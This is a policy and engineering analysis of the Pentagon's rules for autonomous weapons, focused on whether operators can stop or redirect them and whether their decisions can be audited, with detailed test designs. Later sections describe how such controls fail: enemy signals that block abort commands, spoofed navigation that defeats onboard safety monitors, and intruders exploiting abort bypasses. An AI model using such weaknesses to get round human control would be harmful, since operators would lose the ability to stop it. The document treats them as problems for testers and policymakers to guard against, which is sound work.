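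Suppose an armed drone attacks the wrong truck. The manufacturer gives auditors the source code, the design documents and a list of the training images, so they can study how the drone works. But if the drone kept no log, they cannot establish why it chose that truck, even though the manufacturer could argue that it had complied.

The directive's testing rules come closest to requiring the military to keep operational records. After a weapon's initial operational tests, the Pentagon's test office can direct the service that owns it to collect system data to check that later changes have not degraded safety features. The directive does not require the service to preserve the data for investigators.

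The directive also incorporates the five ethical principles for AI that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. AI has to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The traceability principle calls for auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. It, too, covers how people made the system rather than the individual decisions the system makes in use.

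The "Governable" principle supports direction by requiring that people be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. This covers only "terminate" in the Board's "intervene, correct, or terminate", so a weapon whose only control is an abort command could comply.

The 2023 text provides mainly for correction between missions. Before a weapon enters service, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to fix unintended behaviour, but this requirement does not ensure that an operator can redirect a drone in flight.

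The principles apply more widely than the rest of the directive because they cover the Department's AI in general. The mine-hunting vehicle's recognition software should therefore be traceable and governable even though the vehicle carries no weapon. But the principles have no approval process of their own for rejecting a system that falls short.

### Who approves an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon must pass two senior reviews unless it is exempt. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review it before formal development. For the second review, before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group of officials from across the Department supports the reviewers.

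At the first review, officials check whether the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended limits and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They also want a test plan, a plan for applying the ethical principles and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, tests must have shown how the weapon performs under realistic conditions, training and doctrine must be ready, and trained operators must be able to understand the interface and deactivate functions.

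If reviewers first find a poor interface at the second review, the manufacturer has usually already built the weapon around it. Neither list names the 2023 audit clause, so reviewers would consider it only under the principle that AI should be traceable.

The first review comes before formal development, which starts at a fixed point in an acquisition programme, so engineers can build and try early prototypes without it. The second comes before fielding. Calling the weapon a prototype does not avoid this review, because the Department of Defense counts any operational use as fielding, even in a prototyping effort. Trials, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

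Four kinds of weapon need neither review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator selects;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attack by materiel;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of jamming.

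The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was added in 2023. The defensive exemptions make sense when incoming missiles leave little time for approval, but they would probably also cover a Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode, even though Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the requirements for interfaces, testing and audit, and the Department is supposed to document why each one is exempt. But a service normally makes the first judgement about whether its own weapon needs review, and the working group advises when the service asks.

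An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval. If a system is updated every few weeks, somebody has to decide when the small changes together have taken it outside that approval.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The Department of Defense originally excluded the legal review from the waiver, but the 2023 text does not repeat that exclusion. A separate paragraph still requires the services to have lawyers review every autonomous weapon, so a waiver would probably remove only the senior officials' check on that review. The design requirements would also remain in force, but the senior officials would not verify that the weapon meets them before it is used, as they normally would.

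### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

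No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Department may have missed the deadline or issued a text without publishing it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so some legislators may know more than the public. The 2023 text is the latest one publicly available, and it is uncertain whether all its clauses remain in force.

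The memorandum requires the national security agencies to adopt AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability includes being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which combines parts of the Board's observability and directability. A new directive that dropped the clauses on feedback and deactivation would be hard to reconcile with these requirements, so those clauses seem the most likely to be kept.

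The audit clause is more vulnerable to removal. The President's memorandum holds commanders and heads of agencies accountable for protecting civil liberties, but it does not require auditable or explainable AI or mention the 2020 ethical principles. The Department could keep the clause, and testing would be harder without it, but the memorandum does not oblige the Department to do so.

The White House also barred companies from keeping, without the government's knowledge and approval, a means of disabling systems that forces depend on. This protects a unit from losing its equipment because of a commercial dispute. But a manufacturer that discovers its software is mislabelling ambulances may have to persuade the Department to stop using it, instead of turning it off itself.

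Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as putting speed of adoption ahead of cautious governance, whereas Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes it as part of a more cautious turn. The text gives some support to both readings, since it directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and also to test their systems rigorously. The more important question for Directive 3000.09 is whether the Department counts its own senior reviews as unnecessary barriers.

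Other orders from that autumn had mixed effects on direction and audit. An instruction on software development that took effect on 8 September requires teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It also requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The records will help an auditor trace where code came from, but the instruction does not require a weapon to log its decisions.

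Later that month, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim approval so that operators can use a system before its longer-term documentation is complete. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Requiring officials to justify delay is reasonable when drones are attacking a base, but some may find it easier to approve a doubtful system than to explain a refusal.

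Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The command's planners aim for an initial capability by October 2027 and want powers like those of a military service (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Directive 3000.09 gives the main duties for designing and testing weapons to the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. If the new command starts buying its own drones, an updated directive will have to make clear that those duties apply to it too.

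### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The revised joint targeting doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" but foresees AI starting actions while people monitor. According to NDTV, it adds that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

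The doctrine does not violate Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a weapon that starts an attack while a person monitors it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Officials can approve such weapons, and some defensive ones are exempt from this approval.

The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is more than its own rules require. An official also told Bloomberg that the Department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may well describe current practice, but the directive would let the Department change it, and the official did not explain which operational decisions are critical.

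### Could Congress make these requirements law?

A law would be harder to change than a directive, but Congress has so far mostly required information. It must be notified of changes to the directive, and the authorisation act for fiscal 2025 requires periodic reports to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The 2026 proposals, the HALO Act and the Senate committee's draft defence bill, would require records of how weapons select targets, which the directive does not. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Requiring authority is weaker than requiring a person to approve each attack, since a commander can have authority over a weapon that then acts by itself.

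The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. It would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Department, including during operations, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had not yet begun debating its version because a vote to start debate had failed eight days earlier. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include robust guardrails in the final act. None of these provisions is binding until both chambers agree on a text and the President signs it.

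### British, NATO and international texts

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024 to implement the ethical principles it had adopted in 2022. NATO members agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, and the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023.

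| Text | On intervention | On audit | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 and the 2022 principles | Clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life | Relevant people must understand systems and their outputs, and designers must provide for this | Binding within the ministry |
| NATO principles | People can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour | Systems are understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures | Political commitment |
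| Political Declaration | Safeguards, with deactivation as an example | Defence personnel can audit methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation | Not legally binding |

The NATO and international texts closely resemble the American principles, so they are weak evidence that other governments reached the same requirements independently. Their audit provisions, like the American ones, focus on how people develop a system and do not require an unalterable record of its decisions.

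The British text goes further by requiring control throughout a system's life, which covers the choices a commander makes before launch as well as an operator's abort button. It also calls for people to understand outputs. This comes closer to requiring an explanation of a particular decision, although a person can understand an output at the time without leaving a record for investigators. JSP 936 applies to AI across British defence, so it would cover an unarmed mine-hunter or a program that recommends targets.

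### Are the American rules too vague to enforce?

Directive 3000.09 does not state how quickly a weapon must stop, how often an operator must catch a wrong target, or how much a log must contain. Two officials could therefore examine the same drone and disagree about whether it complies.

The case for leaving figures out is that no single figure would suit every weapon. A limit strict enough to protect people under a circling drone could rule out a missile interceptor, and loosening it to allow the interceptor would leave the drone hardly constrained. The directive instead tells the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and to work with the Department's AI office on testable requirements for the ethical principles.

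This is a good argument against a universal figure, but it does not explain why the directive neither sets a deadline for those thresholds nor requires anyone to publish them. The Department could require every programme to state its own figures before the first review, including how long a slow operator would take to abort an attack. Reviewers could then reject a design in which the abort would come too late.

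Secrecy makes it harder to judge how well the reviews work. The directive does not require the Department to announce which weapons it has approved, rejected or exempted by waiver, and the working group has no members from outside the federal government. Although Congress receives reports, the public cannot tell whether reviewers have ever sent a weapon back because its operators could not stop it in time. An annual count of approvals, rejections and waivers would reveal much less to an enemy than publishing a weapon's exact limits would.

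The exclusion of targeting software is the most serious gap. In 2023 the Department of Defense added an explicit statement that the directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets in a day, an officer approves each in a few seconds, and guided missiles strike them. The missiles are semi-autonomous because a person selected their targets, so they need no senior review. The program needs none either if it is not part of a weapon system, even though it largely determined whom to attack.

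The ethical principles still apply to such a program, and developers who follow the September instruction on software should produce some record of how they made it. Neither requires a senior official to check, before the program is used, whether the officer has enough time and information to reject a bad target. The Department could extend the directive's interface and audit clauses to software that nominates targets without requiring two senior reviews for every planning tool.

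## How can a test show that a system meets these requirements?

A test can show that a weapon is directable or auditable only if the requirement defines what counts as failure. "The operator can stop the drone" is too vague, because a manufacturer could meet it by aborting one flight on a clear day. Directive 3000.09 gives no figures, so each programme has to set its own.

It is hard to test whether an autonomous system meets its requirements. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), engineers can write workable requirements for hardware, power and communications, but often cannot for autonomous behaviour. The guidebook's example is a robot arm that must avoid objects while it picks up a tool. If the arm may not touch any objects, it cannot pick up the tool. If engineers list the objects to avoid, the list will not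 cover objects added to the bench later. A stop command is easier to specify because testers know what the machine should do after the operator gives it.

### A stop command that can fail its test

MITRE's guide provides general wording for such requirements, and the time limits come from a time budget. The table below applies both to the attack drone from the earlier example, which needs one second to receive an abort command and two seconds to pull out of its dive. The other figures are illustrative.

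| Part of the requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Abort", given with one action from the operator's usual screen |
| Starting state | Any phase of flight until four seconds before impact |
| Link | The standard radio link, with up to 20 per cent of messages lost |
| Safe state | Weapon disarmed, drone climbing away and then circling in a preset area |
| Time | Off its attack path within three seconds of the command |
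| Success rate | At least 99.9 per cent |

Each row rules out an easy way to pass. If the test didn't specify a starting state, the manufacturer could run every trial in level flight, where aborting is simplest. A drone that aborted its attack and fell on a nearby street would count as a success if the test didn't specify a safe state.

The system needs a separate requirement for losing the control link. It might state that a drone must break off any attack and fly to the holding area if it has received no signal for 30 seconds. Testers could check this by switching off the transmitter at random moments. Commands to redirect the drone or veto one target also need separate trials.

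These trials test the machine, but not whether a person would press the button in time. To test that, testers need operators from ordinary units, with their normal workload, who don't know which flights will go wrong. The requirement might be that the drone reaches its safe state within 13 seconds of the display first showing a wrong target, in at least 90 per cent of trials. Most flights should have a correct target, and testers should set a limit on needless aborts, so that an operator can't pass by aborting every flight.

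The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires the services' operational testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent unintended results. They must also evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. The manual sets no time limit or pass rate for either, so testers could follow it and still have no agreed threshold for failing a system.

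### Can strangers reconstruct the decision?

Evaluators can give the system's record to people who did not build or operate it and ask them what happened. This is a better test than having the manufacturer show that a log file exists, which does not show that anyone can use it.

For the mine-hunting vehicle, the requirement might be that two outside analysts reconstruct 59 randomly chosen decisions in two weeks without an error, using only the record and a description of its format. For each decision, they would have to establish what the sonar recorded, which software version was running, which alternatives the planner rejected, what the operator saw and when each command arrived. If a neural network chose the label, they would have to reproduce the label but not explain it.

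Testers need an independent account of the test to check the analysts' findings against. They can make one by tracking the vehicle with separate instruments and filming the operator's screen. They should also deliberately introduce faults, such as a false satellite position, an outdated recognition model or a command that arrives four seconds late. If the analysts report that the vehicle was on course when the testers had spoofed its position, the record has failed the test, even if it looks complete.

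The testers should choose which decisions to examine after the mission, so that the manufacturer cannot keep fuller records of them. They can also alter entries in a copy of the record and see whether the analysts notice. Some missions should end with a sudden loss of power, because an accident may end the same way.

### Five hundred and sixty-five questions

Requirements writers also need to know which abilities to ask for. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) of CNA, the Navy's federally funded research centre, tried to collect them all in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*. They drew on almost 200 documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, including national AI strategies, military targeting doctrine and material on self-driving cars and facial recognition.

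The team extracted 4,641 concerns, which it called "risk elements". It then removed duplicates, split entries that contained more than one idea, and kept only legal or ethical concerns that arose from autonomy and could be measured or acted on. It sorted the remaining 565 into 13 groups, including command and control, operational audit logs, and the adequacy of testing.

Each element of the list is a question. The questions about intervention include whether an operator can reject automated decision-making at any time, and whether an operator who suddenly has to take over will have been engaged enough to understand the situation. The questions about records include whether the system logs every command and every loss of signal, whether people without technical training can understand the data, and whether an operator can retrace the steps that led to an action.

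A programme manager would discard the questions that do not apply and divide the rest into essential and desirable requirements. A commander would use the list before a mission, much as a pilot uses a pre-flight checklist. If the answer to a question is "no", the commander can still use the system but has to reduce the risk or accept it. Stumborg and colleagues note, for example, that audit logs may be impossible on disposable systems. They did not rank the questions, because importance depends on the mission and counting how often documents mention a topic would be misleading. For example, only two of their documents raised the ability to recognise an enemy's surrender.

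They also recommended that "ethical use enablers", the technologies behind these abilities, be a mandatory performance requirement for every such system. A manufacturer that failed to deliver them would then generally not be paid. This would give the Pentagon's ethical principles much more force, if the questions make good contract terms.

Many of these requirements cannot yet be tested as written. For example, the CNA team turns "Can the system recognise a Red Cross?" into "The system shall recognise a Red Cross", but testers would still need to know at what distance, in what weather and how often. Mechanical conversion can also reverse the intended meaning. One question is whether the system can engage a target without an operator's validation when that target is on no planned list. Rewritten as a "shall" statement, it would require the system to do so.

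To validate the list, the team sent it to Defense Department specialists in weapons review, testing and introducing new systems to the fleet. The specialists sometimes disagreed, and the team had no authority to settle their disagreements. This was a reasonable way to check for missing topics, but it did not test whether programmes that use the list write better requirements or have fewer accidents. The list is most useful as a prompt for people who will then supply the numbers for their own requirements.

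### How many trials are enough?

Suppose each abort fails with probability *p*, and one trial's result does not affect another's. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 per cent.

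| Success rate to show | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The number of decisions in the audit test, 59, comes from the second row. An analyst who makes no errors on them has shown an error rate of at most about 5 per cent.

A good system can easily fail a test that requires 3,000 trials without a failure. A drone whose aborts fail once in 2,000 attempts fails half as often as a 99.9 per cent requirement allows, but it has only about a 22 per cent chance of passing. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need to fail only about once in 28,000 attempts. To avoid rejecting good drones, a programme should plan for more trials and allow a few failures.

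The figure for one drone is also a poor measure of a swarm's reliability. If each of 100 drones obeys an abort 99.9 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, at least one drone will carry on in nearly one swarm abort in ten. The drones may also interfere with each other, for example by all climbing into the same airspace, which only trials with the whole group can reveal.

The failure rate that a test can rule out depends on the number of independent trials. Suppose testers run 300 aborts a day for ten days, and the main danger is a weather condition that would make every abort fail on the day it occurs. The testers have sampled only ten days of weather. If no abort fails, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the condition occurs on fewer than about 26 per cent of days.

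The result also depends on the mix of conditions in the trials. If only 60 of 3,000 clean trials involve jamming, the upper bound on the failure rate under jamming is about 5 per cent. The overall figure of 99.9 per cent would be true of the trials as a whole but would dangerously mislead a commander who expects the enemy to jam every flight. Testers should therefore set a separate number of trials for each condition that matters, even though this multiplies the total.

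### Why the count expires

The results of 3,000 trials apply only to the software version tested. An update to the camera software might occupy the processor for an extra two seconds and delay every abort, even with the abort code unchanged. If a test range can run 20 live aborts a day, 3,000 will take 150 working days. A manufacturer that updates its software monthly will have replaced the tested version several times before the trials finish.

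Developers can preserve some of the evidence from earlier trials by isolating the abort function from the rest of the software, with its own processor time and its own access to the controls. The Department of Defense recommends this kind of code isolation. After an update, the earlier trials still count to the extent that engineers can show that the update does not affect the isolated function. If they cannot show this, they have to start counting trials from zero again.

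A system that learns during operations changes without an update, so later trials test a somewhat different system from earlier ones, and their combined results may not describe the current system. The Defense Science Board concluded that testers cannot exhaustively test such software. It also noted that testers may have no single correct answer to test against, because the software may find a better one as it gains experience. Even before deployment, training a model several times on the same data may produce different models, according to the Department of Defense.

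The 3/*n* bound also assumes that conditions in war arise about as often as they did in the trials. An enemy can deliberately create conditions that were rare in the trials, so running more random trials offers little protection. Suppose a certain pattern of radio interference blocks the abort command and would occur by chance in one flight in 5,000. Testers would have about a 55 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without meeting it. An enemy who discovers the pattern can transmit it on every flight, raising the failure rate from one in 5,000 to nearly 100 per cent.

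### The Defense Science Board's answers

Instead of relying on conventional tests alone, the Board proposed several methods to use together.

Simulation makes it practical to test a large number of cases. Engineers generate thousands of random but realistic scenarios, run the software through them and measure how often it meets the standard. They then repeat selected cases with the real system, especially those near the limits of its performance, to check that it behaves as it did in simulation. The Defense Science Board reported that Israel's main state aerospace company had used a simulator called Gazebo in this way.

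A computer might run 100,000 simulated aborts overnight, but these cannot reveal problems caused by anything the model leaves out. If the model omits radio echoes off buildings, for example, the simulated drone will never miss a command because of one. Confidence in the simulator depends on how many live trials it has been compared with. If 60 randomly chosen live trials all match their simulations, as many as 5 per cent of cases could still differ, whether the engineers have simulated a thousand cases or a million. The Board also found that some programmes built models to explore early designs and then did not keep them up to date.

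The Board wanted testing of software that changes to continue throughout the system's life. Developers would release a basic version, let users try it, add functions in small steps and return to an earlier version if the new one behaved badly. The Board criticised the Pentagon's rigid separation of developmental testing, which helps engineers improve a system, from operational testing, which examines whether ordinary users can do their jobs with it. It suggested starting with logistics software, because experts can quickly judge whether a delivery plan is good.

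Weapons and mine-hunters give much slower feedback. If a mine-hunter labels a mine as a rock, the error may go unnoticed until a ship hits the mine. Operators also seldom need to abort, so years of service may test the abort function only a few times. Continuous testing works best for functions that people use often and can check soon afterwards. For the rest, units would have to schedule practice aborts after each significant update.

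Because an enemy can choose the conditions, the Board proposed red teams, which search for weaknesses deliberately and so might find the radio pattern that 3,000 random trials missed. The Board wanted them to know the mission and the system well, but to think independently of the programme. It also wanted help from the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, which have experience of attacking and defending networks. A red team can prove that a fault exists by finding it, but if it finds nothing, that shows only that this team did not succeed with the skills and time it had. Its attempts do not belong in the 3/*n* count, because it did not choose them at random.

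The Board's remaining method checks commands during the mission. A robot can carry a monitor that simulates each incoming command before the robot executes it. If the predicted result breaks a fixed rule, such as a ban on leaving the permitted area, the monitor blocks the command. This can stop an operator's mistake as well as a false order from an intruder. Engineers can also keep the rules short and unchanged while they update the rest of the software, so the monitor's test results stay valid for longer.

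A monitor depends on its rules and information, so spoofed navigation or poor target recognition can defeat it, just as they defeat limits set before launch. It also adds delay. If it spends two seconds simulating every command, an abort that must take effect within three seconds will come too late. Designers could let aborts skip the check, but then an intruder could stop the drone at will. For an attack drone, I expect most commanders would accept that risk, because a needless abort usually does less harm than a failed one.

 

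In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, when the link could not provide live updates, a simulator at the operator's workstation predicted what the robot was doing. Such a prediction helps operators during short interruptions, but it cannot show that the real robot has slipped.

### Current guidance, and the capacity to follow it

According to a briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, the Pentagon's instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and its guidebooks explain how to do it. The manual of December 2024 covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The guidebook of September 2025 covers developmental tests of autonomous systems. An earlier guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers AI more widely.

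The manual adopts much of what the Board wanted. Before a system enters service, the programme manager must decide which later events will trigger new tests. The test organisations must support monitoring in the field, including ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version or safer mode. They must also keep a set of test data that the developers never see, because developers who had seen it could tune the software to pass the tests without making it perform well on other data.

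The manual's largest gap is that, as issued, it does not cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or generative AI, which includes language models. The Department of Defense planned to add them once suitable test procedures had matured. The manual's procedures therefore do not apply to a drone that learned to manoeuvre by reinforcement learning or a language model that drafts attack plans. The guidebook on autonomous systems also excludes decision aids that do not act physically, such as software that only recommends targets.

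Testers may also lack the equipment to follow the guidance. In September 2025, nine years after the Board asked for extensive simulation, the Department of Defense reported that tools for realistic simulation of autonomous systems were undeveloped or at an early stage of development. It also said that test infrastructure was outdated and that ranges lacked the software to evaluate how autonomous systems behave and interact. Individual programmes had built most of the few existing tools for their own use, so other programmes may have to pay to build similar ones.

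To get more from the existing ranges, CNAS (2025) recommended that the Pentagon broaden its test-safety policies to reflect the different risks of uncrewed systems. A failed abort over an empty range may destroy an expensive drone, but there is no pilot on board. Under such policies, testers could accept more crashes and run harder trials, as long as they kept people on the ground out of the way.

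Qualified staff may be scarcer than test ranges. The manual requires test teams to include experts in AI or autonomy, and the guidebook lists personnel among the main challenges. The services' own agencies run most operational tests, while the Pentagon's operational test office oversees the important ones and reviews their plans and results. The proposed two-thirds cut to that office's funding would therefore not necessarily reduce the number of trials, but it would leave fewer independent reviewers to check whether 3,000 successful aborts included enough trials under jamming.

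## Should prototypes and experiments come before a large acquisition programme?

Before specifying how fast a drone must abort or what its log must contain, a programme manager has to find out what operators and investigators need. One way is to let them try a working prototype first. The Defense Science Board favoured this approach in 2016. It recommended no major new programmes for autonomy and instead proposed ten demonstration projects that it thought could start immediately.

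### The ten projects

| Project | Estimated cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Software that warns of cyber-attacks by combining secret and public data | $50 million | 3 years |
| On-board processing of surveillance images | $80 million | 3 years |
| Rapid analysis of captured phones and computers | $20–30 million | 2–3 years |
| Automatic sharing of radio frequencies (two parallel efforts) | $400 million and $180 million | 5 years and 3 years |
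| Undersea vehicles that hunt for mines | $60 million a year | 3 years |
| Automated response to cyber-attacks | $50 million a year | 2–3 years |
| Large undersea vehicles that release smaller armed ones | $60 million | 3 years |
| Unmanned aircraft for small ground units | $40 million | 3 years |
| Software that predicts which supplies units will need | $10 million | 2 years |
| A robotic warehouse that units can relocate | $30 million | 3 years |

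Together the projects would have cost about $1.2 billion. The work on radio frequencies accounts for $580 million of that, so it is hard to call it a small experiment.

The Board set measurable targets for some projects but not others. The image-processing software had to have a better than 90 per cent chance of including the target in what it sent to the ground, using only the radio capacity available in a contested area. It would then have to detect and track surface-to-air missiles in Red Flag, a large air-combat exercise. The supply software was to recommend plans based on earlier missions, but the Board did not specify how good the recommendations had to be, so almost any working version could have counted as a success.

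### Aircraft for a Marine squad

The project on unmanned aircraft for ground units has some of the most detailed criteria. The Board found that small units rarely benefited from drones in a sudden fight. Two soldiers had to stop what they were doing to launch a hand-held Raven, and larger drones under central control often arrived too late. The Board proposed keeping a group of aircraft in the air over a wide area. A squad would ask for a result, such as jamming or a view of the next street, and the aircraft would allocate the task among themselves.

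The Marine Corps, DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and a non-profit laboratory were to try this in a Marine training exercise within three years. The Board's main requirements were:

- at least ten aircraft, between them equipped for surveillance, jamming, communications and strikes, with a harmless substitute for the weapon;
- flights of at least 12 hours with a payload of 2 to 12 kg;
- a ground crew of no more than three who can recover, refuel and relaunch an aircraft in under 15 minutes;
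- control equipment for the squad that weighs less than 1 kg.

An aircraft that needs 20 minutes on the ground clearly fails. But the criteria do not measure whether a squad gets help sooner than it would from existing drones, which was the reason for the project. They also do not require a record of why an aircraft chose its target. They set no time limit for calling off a strike, so the Marines could have met every criterion without learning whether a squad leader could stop an attack in time. The Board did require a communications link whenever lethal force was involved, but it also wanted to free users from monitoring the aircraft.

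### Would the reasons survive a larger budget?

The study's co-chairs wrote in their covering memo that they did not recommend major programmes because of the "current budget environment". They added that the projects would demonstrate value to military users and serve as pilots for the Board's wider reforms of design, testing and training. C4ISRNET reported the points about the budget and users when the study came out.

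A third reason comes from the Board's chapters on engineering and acquisition, which discuss how to divide work between people and machines. The Board saw a dilemma because programmes with tightly constrained designs tend to succeed but may produce something of limited use, while those whose requirements keep changing tend to cost more and do worse. Users of autonomous systems often want to keep the division of work open because they expect the machine to take on more over time. The Board warned that designing a system to be either fully manual or fully autonomous could be an expensive way to satisfy them.

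The Board therefore wanted designers to decide early how to divide the work between people and the machine, and to build the system in modules so that the machine's share could grow later. To divide the work sensibly, designers need evidence before they write the requirements. The Board placed experiments and early ideas about how to use the system before the operational requirements in the system's life cycle. It suggested starting with simulation and war games, then modifying existing equipment and building new prototypes to explore what a machine can do when it isn't designed around a human driver or pilot.

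The first reason would not apply to a programme with a large budget. Showing value to users would matter less, since a well-funded service could buy a whole fleet and let its sailors judge the vehicles' value. The argument about dividing the work would hold at least as well, because a larger programme would repeat a bad division in more vehicles. The Commission on Government Procurement (1972) made a similar point about choosing weapons in general. It said that studies and limited laboratory tests are cheap but provide "low-confidence information" when a system depends on new technology, and that a poor early choice can be enormously costly.

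### What people learn by using a system

Operators often cannot list the controls they need until they have used the machine. Reaper crews wrote starting values on their screens with dry-erase markers because the displays did not keep them. A few weeks of trials with a prototype control station might have revealed this need while it was still cheap to meet.

The Board's mine-laying project would have raised a harder question of control. A large undersea vehicle would release smaller armed ones to wait for enemy ships. The smaller vehicles have to be active from the moment of release unless they can receive messages, in which case they may stay passive until a commander orders them to attack. This gives the commander more time to decide, but only if messages get through underwater. Trials would show how often they do, and so whether the commander has this extra control in practice.

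Investigators can also use prototype trials to check whether the logs record enough. If outsiders cannot tell from a trial's log what the operator saw, the engineers need to record the display as well. This may mean connecting one more recorder on a prototype, but once a fleet is in service it means changing equipment on every control ship.

Changes become harder once engineers freeze the design, because each one then needs formal approval and may affect a contract. *A Formula for Action* (1986), by the President's Blue Ribbon Commission on Defense Management (the Packard Commission), found that specifications for a major weapon typically ran to thousands of pages. Firms competed to meet them and had little incentive to suggest changes. A fixed-price contract could then lock in overstated requirements and leave almost no room to trade one feature for another. Under such a contract, adding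 even a useful "look again" command to a mine-hunter could require renegotiation, new tests and new training.

A simple calculation shows when an experiment is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the design contains a serious flaw in the division of work, *d* the chance that the experiment reveals it, *s* the saving from fixing it early and *c* the cost of the experiment. On average, the experiment pays for itself if

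*p* × *d* × *s* > *c*

Suppose the experiment costs $40 million and would reveal 70 per cent of such flaws. Fixing the flaw costs $20 million at that stage but $300 million after the freeze, so *s* is $280 million. The experiment is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above about 20 per cent. For a new kind of armed drone, that chance may well be higher. For a minor upgrade to a familiar vehicle, it might be 5 per cent, and the expected saving of about $10 million would not cover the cost of the experiment.

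The figures are invented, and nobody knows *p* precisely beforehand. The calculation also omits the cost of delay and the harm a flaw might do in service. Still, it shows why requiring every programme to build a prototype would waste money.

### What earlier programmes can and cannot prove

Packard had argued for prototypes long before he led the commission. As deputy secretary of defense in 1971, he told Congress that two practices had consistently raised costs and produced poor results: "excessive reliance on paper studies" and starting production before engineers had sufficiently completed development. Acquisition Talk's *David Packard pitches prototyping* (2018) reproduces the testimony.

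The Packard Commission's evidence came from successful programmes. It relied partly on an earlier study in which the Defense Science Board compared typical military programmes with four commercial ones of similar size and complexity: the IBM 360 computer, the Boeing 767, an AT&T telephone switch and a Hughes communications satellite. Each commercial product took about half as long to develop and cost correspondingly less. The commission also looked at several military programmes that had used streamlined procedures, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, and found that they had matched the commercial schedules.

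It identified six features that the most successful commercial programmes shared. Their managers built and tested prototypes of unproven technology before approving the final design. They also had a short chain of command, stable plans and funding, few reports to write, small and capable staffs, and regular contact with users.

The commission deliberately searched for excellent programmes and compared them with typical ones, so prototyping could be as common among failures it never examined as among the successes. Even if the gap in speed is real, any of the other five features could explain it. Stable funding alone might save years. The examples show that complex products can be developed faster, but not how much prototypes contributed.

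The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, also drew lessons from leading companies and attributed their more predictable results to identifying and controlling design and manufacturing risks early. A prototype helps mainly with design risk. Engineers who build one drone by hand may prove that its abort command works without learning whether a factory can make 1,000 drones whose abort commands all work. Companies can also choose products that suit the technology they have, whereas a military service may have to respond to whatever an enemy builds.

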